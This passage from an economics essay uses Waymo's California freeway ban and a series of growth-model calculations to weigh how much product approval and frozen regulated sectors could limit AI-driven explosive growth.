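Driverless cars are a better test of the argument about safety-critical work. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published in Fortune, that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injuries or worse.

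On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

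It was the second interruption of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept driving into construction zones. The new ban has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Unlike a fixed delay before approval, this constraint began after the product was in use, when the regulator withdrew permission. It is also narrow, since the cars still run on city streets. Like device approval for software that reads medical scans, it restricts a product and leaves the work to people, in this case driving on freeways.

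Regulation also explains only part of the pause. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Two are in California, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. In the other three, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the company stopped voluntarily, possibly because it feared lawsuits, a loss of trust or similar bans elsewhere.

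Narayanan and Kapoor's framework fits the history of driverless cars well. After two decades of development, companies still find rare situations that their software handles badly, and they expand in steps that regulators can reverse. Despite a very good driving record, driverless cars are still a small part of transport. Half a million rides a week is about 26 million a year, or one for every 13 Americans.

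Someone who expects faster change could argue that the same facts show excessive caution. If Waymo's cars really cause far fewer injuries, sending passengers back to human drivers may cause more harm than the ban prevents. But the 82% figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software also makes its past record hard to interpret. He thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

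How the ban ends could help show whether regulatory approval or the difficulty of learning to drive safely in unusual conditions is the greater limit. If Waymo fixes the problem within weeks and California takes a year to accept the evidence, approval will have caused most of the delay. If the fix itself takes a year, a faster regulator could have done little to shorten the delay.

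## One regulated sector put through the different models

Modelers and critics disagree partly because they have different constraints in mind. The table lists the main cases, and its fourth column shows whether paying more could get someone a product or permit sooner.

| Case | Rules on AI or on products | Form of the constraint | Can money shorten it? | Does it end? | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
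| Davidson's models | Neither | No approval step | – | – | None in the equations |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, restrictions on AI | AI | Limits on training, bans on some uses | Partly, as training gets cheaper | Probably, because the gains are so large | Unlikely to block explosive growth |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, investment lag | Neither, though permits could cause it | Smoothed lag | No | No | Cuts 30% to 16.5% if the lag averages five years |
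| GATE, default | Neither | Adjustment cost | Yes | No | Slows growth somewhat |
| GATE, optional cap | AI | Ceiling on training runs | No | Only if the user lifts it | Stops automation partway |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | AI | Bans by sector, or taxes | Taxes yes, bans no | Yes | Postpones gains to avoid damage |
| Jones and Tonetti, permanent human tasks | Neither, though a ban on automation would act the same way | Weak link | No | Never | Growth falls in the end to about 0.5% |
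| Dourado | Mostly products | Refusals, delays and costs | Sometimes | Only if governments change the rules | The largest industries keep growing slowly |
| Clancy | Both | Many small bottlenecks | Sometimes | Yes, slowly | Leaves a 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth |
| Hammond | Institutions in general | Close to a capacity limit | Hardly | Only under different institutions | Makes sustained 30% growth hard to imagine |
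| Amodei, on drug trials | Products | Fixed delay of about a year | No, but better drugs need smaller trials | No | Still allows 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Both | Gradual adoption | Little | Gradually | Spreads the gains over decades |

The formal models mostly leave out product approval, which is discussed mainly in work without equations. Applying the same formulas to one regulated sector makes the two kinds of work easier to compare.

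### A quarter of the economy, frozen

Suppose approval rules hold a quarter of the economy at today's output while everything else becomes unlimited. Write f for the regulated sector's share, here 0.25. If no workers or capital can move into the sector, total output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks that become free, written in terms of the share that does not. Now suppose the workers and capital that the rest of the economy no longer needs can move into the regulated sector and expand it. The factor becomes

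(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

which is Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for tasks left to people, with σ in place of ρ. The two exponents differ by exactly 1, so the second factor is always 1/f times the first. Here that is four times, because the sector ends up with four times its present inputs.

The percentages in brackets are the average yearly growth if the whole gain takes ten years.

| σ | Sector's output stays frozen | Freed inputs expand the sector |
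|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 1.8 times (6%) | 7 times (22%) |
| 0.5 | 4 times (15%) | 16 times (32%) |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 8.4 times (24%) | 34 times (42%) |

Ten years of 30% annual growth multiplies output by 13.8, and only two of the six cases allow an increase that large. Both require freed workers and capital to expand the sector and σ to be at least 0.5. In the worst case, 30% annual growth would use up the entire gain in just over two years.

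Which column applies depends on the rule. If a law reserves nursing for people, former office workers can retrain as nurses, and the second column is a fair description. If a city issues only 1,000 building permits a year, a thousand extra builders won't raise that number. A limit on approvals therefore belongs in the first column, where no case passes, unless the agency can employ some of the freed workers as reviewers.

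The choice of σ matters about as much. Erdil and Besiroglu write that ρ would have to be below about −2 to block a massive rise in output, and they think such values may be implausible. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3, so a reader who accepts it already has most of the case against explosive growth, regardless of what regulators do.

Assuming unlimited growth in the rest of the economy favours the optimists. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, compared with an American labour force of 165 million people. But the assumption matters less than it seems to when the regulated sector is frozen. With σ at 0.5, total output would rise 3.3-fold if the rest of the economy grew 13.8-fold, compared with 4-fold if it grew without limit.

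### A frozen sector is not a fixed delay

The long approval times that critics often cite, such as the years a power station waits for permits, delay a sector's growth but do not freeze its output. In the earlier example of an agency that takes five years over each design, approvals keep growing, only later. Output stays frozen only if the agency refuses new products or cannot handle more of them.

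To compare growth rates, suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the unregulated part of the economy, initially three-quarters of the total, starts growing by 30% a year. In the first case, the regulated quarter does not grow. In the second, it grows by 3% a year. In the third, which has a five-year approval delay, it grows by 3% a year for five years, while products developed before the acceleration go through approval, and then by 30% a year.

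| | Sector frozen | Sector grows by 3% a year | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth in year 1 | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| Total growth in year 5 | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Total growth in year 10 | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| Total growth in year 20 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 30% |
| Output after 10 years | 3.3 times | 4.2 times | 8.9 times |
| Output after 20 years | 3.9 times | 7.0 times | 123 times |

With no constraint at all, output would be 13.8 times as large after ten years and 190 times after twenty. The delay costs the economy about a third of its output from year 5 onwards, which is a very large loss, but it leaves the growth rate at 30%. (This holds only for products outside the reinvestment loop.)

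Anyone who cites approval times and then reasons as if the sector were frozen therefore needs a further premise. Several are available:

- The agency's capacity may grow more slowly than the number of applications, so that faster invention only lengthens the queue.
- Officials or courts may refuse the products outright. Dourado's examples of local land-use rules and the ban on supersonic flight are of this type, and for them a frozen sector is the right model. The rising cost of clinical trials, which he also cites, would need one of the other premises.
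- The forecast may simply be a short one. For the first five years, the last two columns of the table are identical, and with a ten-year delay they would be identical for ten years. A critic who only wants to rule out explosive growth in the next decade can treat a ten-year delay as a slow sector without any extra assumption.

The argument from a short forecast does not require any assumption about how agencies will behave once AI speeds up invention. It applies only until the delay has passed, after which growth returns to 30%.

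Modellers who treat delay as a cost make the opposite assumption, that firms can shorten it by spending money. Suppose a rule doubles the cost of everything in the regulated quarter of the economy but lets the sector expand to meet demand. With σ at 0.5, total output is 18% lower than without the rule, but it grows at the same rate. This is a reasonable model of a permit that a developer can speed up by hiring more lawyers and engineers but, like GATE's adjustment cost, a poor model of a legally required three-year trial.

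### A sector that grows at its own slow rate

Regulated industries rarely stop growing entirely. In the middle column of the table, the regulated sector grows by 3% a year, and total growth falls towards 3% because of the Baumol effect. The sector's share of spending rises from 25% at the start to 77% by year 10 and 97% by year 20, so the whole economy's growth rate gradually approaches the sector's.

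Growth can still be very fast before it settles at that rate. Total growth stays above 10% for nine years, and after two decades output is seven times as large. If output in the rest of the economy became unlimited within ten years, total output would rise 5.4-fold in that time, an average of 18% a year, and growth would then settle at 3%. So even if a forecast of slow long-run growth is correct, we can infer little from it about the first decade or two.

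Jones and Tonetti's forecast based on past trends, in which people keep 3% of tasks, shows a much milder version of the same pattern.

### How much of the economy needs approval

Jones and Tonetti use cost shares because the share of tasks is hard to observe. Readers can therefore check the assumed quarter against official statistics on value added, which is an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives a detailed breakdown for 2023 in *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), though it warns that the finest detail is significantly lower in quality than the totals.

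| Industry | Share of US GDP, 2023 | Parts that new approvals restrict less |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 7.4% | Social assistance (0.7%), nursing and residential care (0.7%) |
| Construction | 4.4% | Maintenance and repair (0.7%) |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.4% | Trucking (0.9%), couriers (0.4%), warehousing (0.4%) |
| Utilities | 1.6% | Running existing plants and networks |
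| Total | 16.8% | |

Industries' shares of GDP change slowly. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts construction at 4.5%, transport at 3.3% and utilities at 1.5% in the second quarter of 2024. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts education, health care and social assistance together at 8.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the same as two years earlier. The Bureau also puts utilities at 1.5% in late 2025, compared with 1.6% in late 2005.

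A quarter of GDP is therefore too high for these four industries, even if every part of them needed approval. The only easy way to reach it is to add housing, which is another 9.5% of GDP and brings the total to 26.3%. Most of that 9.5% is the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves. Including housing is defensible because land-use rules restrict the supply of homes, but existing homes keep providing shelter without any new permit.

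Likewise, a doctor can see another patient, and a haulier can buy another truck of an approved model, without waiting for a regulator to assess anything new. Doctors need licences, but these restrict who may do the work, so in the example they belong with the bans on automation.

A narrower count, limited to activities where new products or sites usually need permission, comes to 7.3% of GDP: new construction (3.7%), electric power (1.3%), drug manufacturing (0.9%), air transport (0.6%), aerospace manufacturing (0.5%) and medical equipment (0.3%). Adding hospitals, through which many new treatments reach patients, would bring the figure to 9.6%. About 10% is a better central guess than a quarter, at least for the United States, since other countries have different industries and rules.

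### The same calculation with a tenth

With f at 10%, four of the six cases pass the 13.8 threshold instead of two. The last two columns give the largest regulated share that would still allow ten years of 30% growth.

| σ | Output if 10% stays frozen | Output if freed inputs expand it | Largest share that passes if frozen | Largest share that passes if inputs can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 0.2% | 16% |
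| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 7% | 27% |
| 0.61 | 35 times | 345 times | 18% | 36% |

If the frozen tenth grew by 3% a year, the rise over a decade at σ = 0.5 would be 13.4-fold rather than 10-fold, just short of the threshold. Small changes to the assumptions could push it over.

At σ = 0.3, by contrast, freezing almost any sector would prevent a decade of explosive growth. Electric power makes up only 1.3% of GDP, yet freezing it alone would limit the rise in total output to 6.4-fold. That may be about right for electricity, which data centres and factories cannot do without. It is much less believable for medical equipment or air travel, where a shortage would hurt patients and passengers but would not stop other industries from expanding. Neither a single σ for the whole economy nor an industry's share of GDP can distinguish these cases, so the most useful missing number is a measure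 of how well the rest of the economy could manage with a fixed supply of each regulated product.
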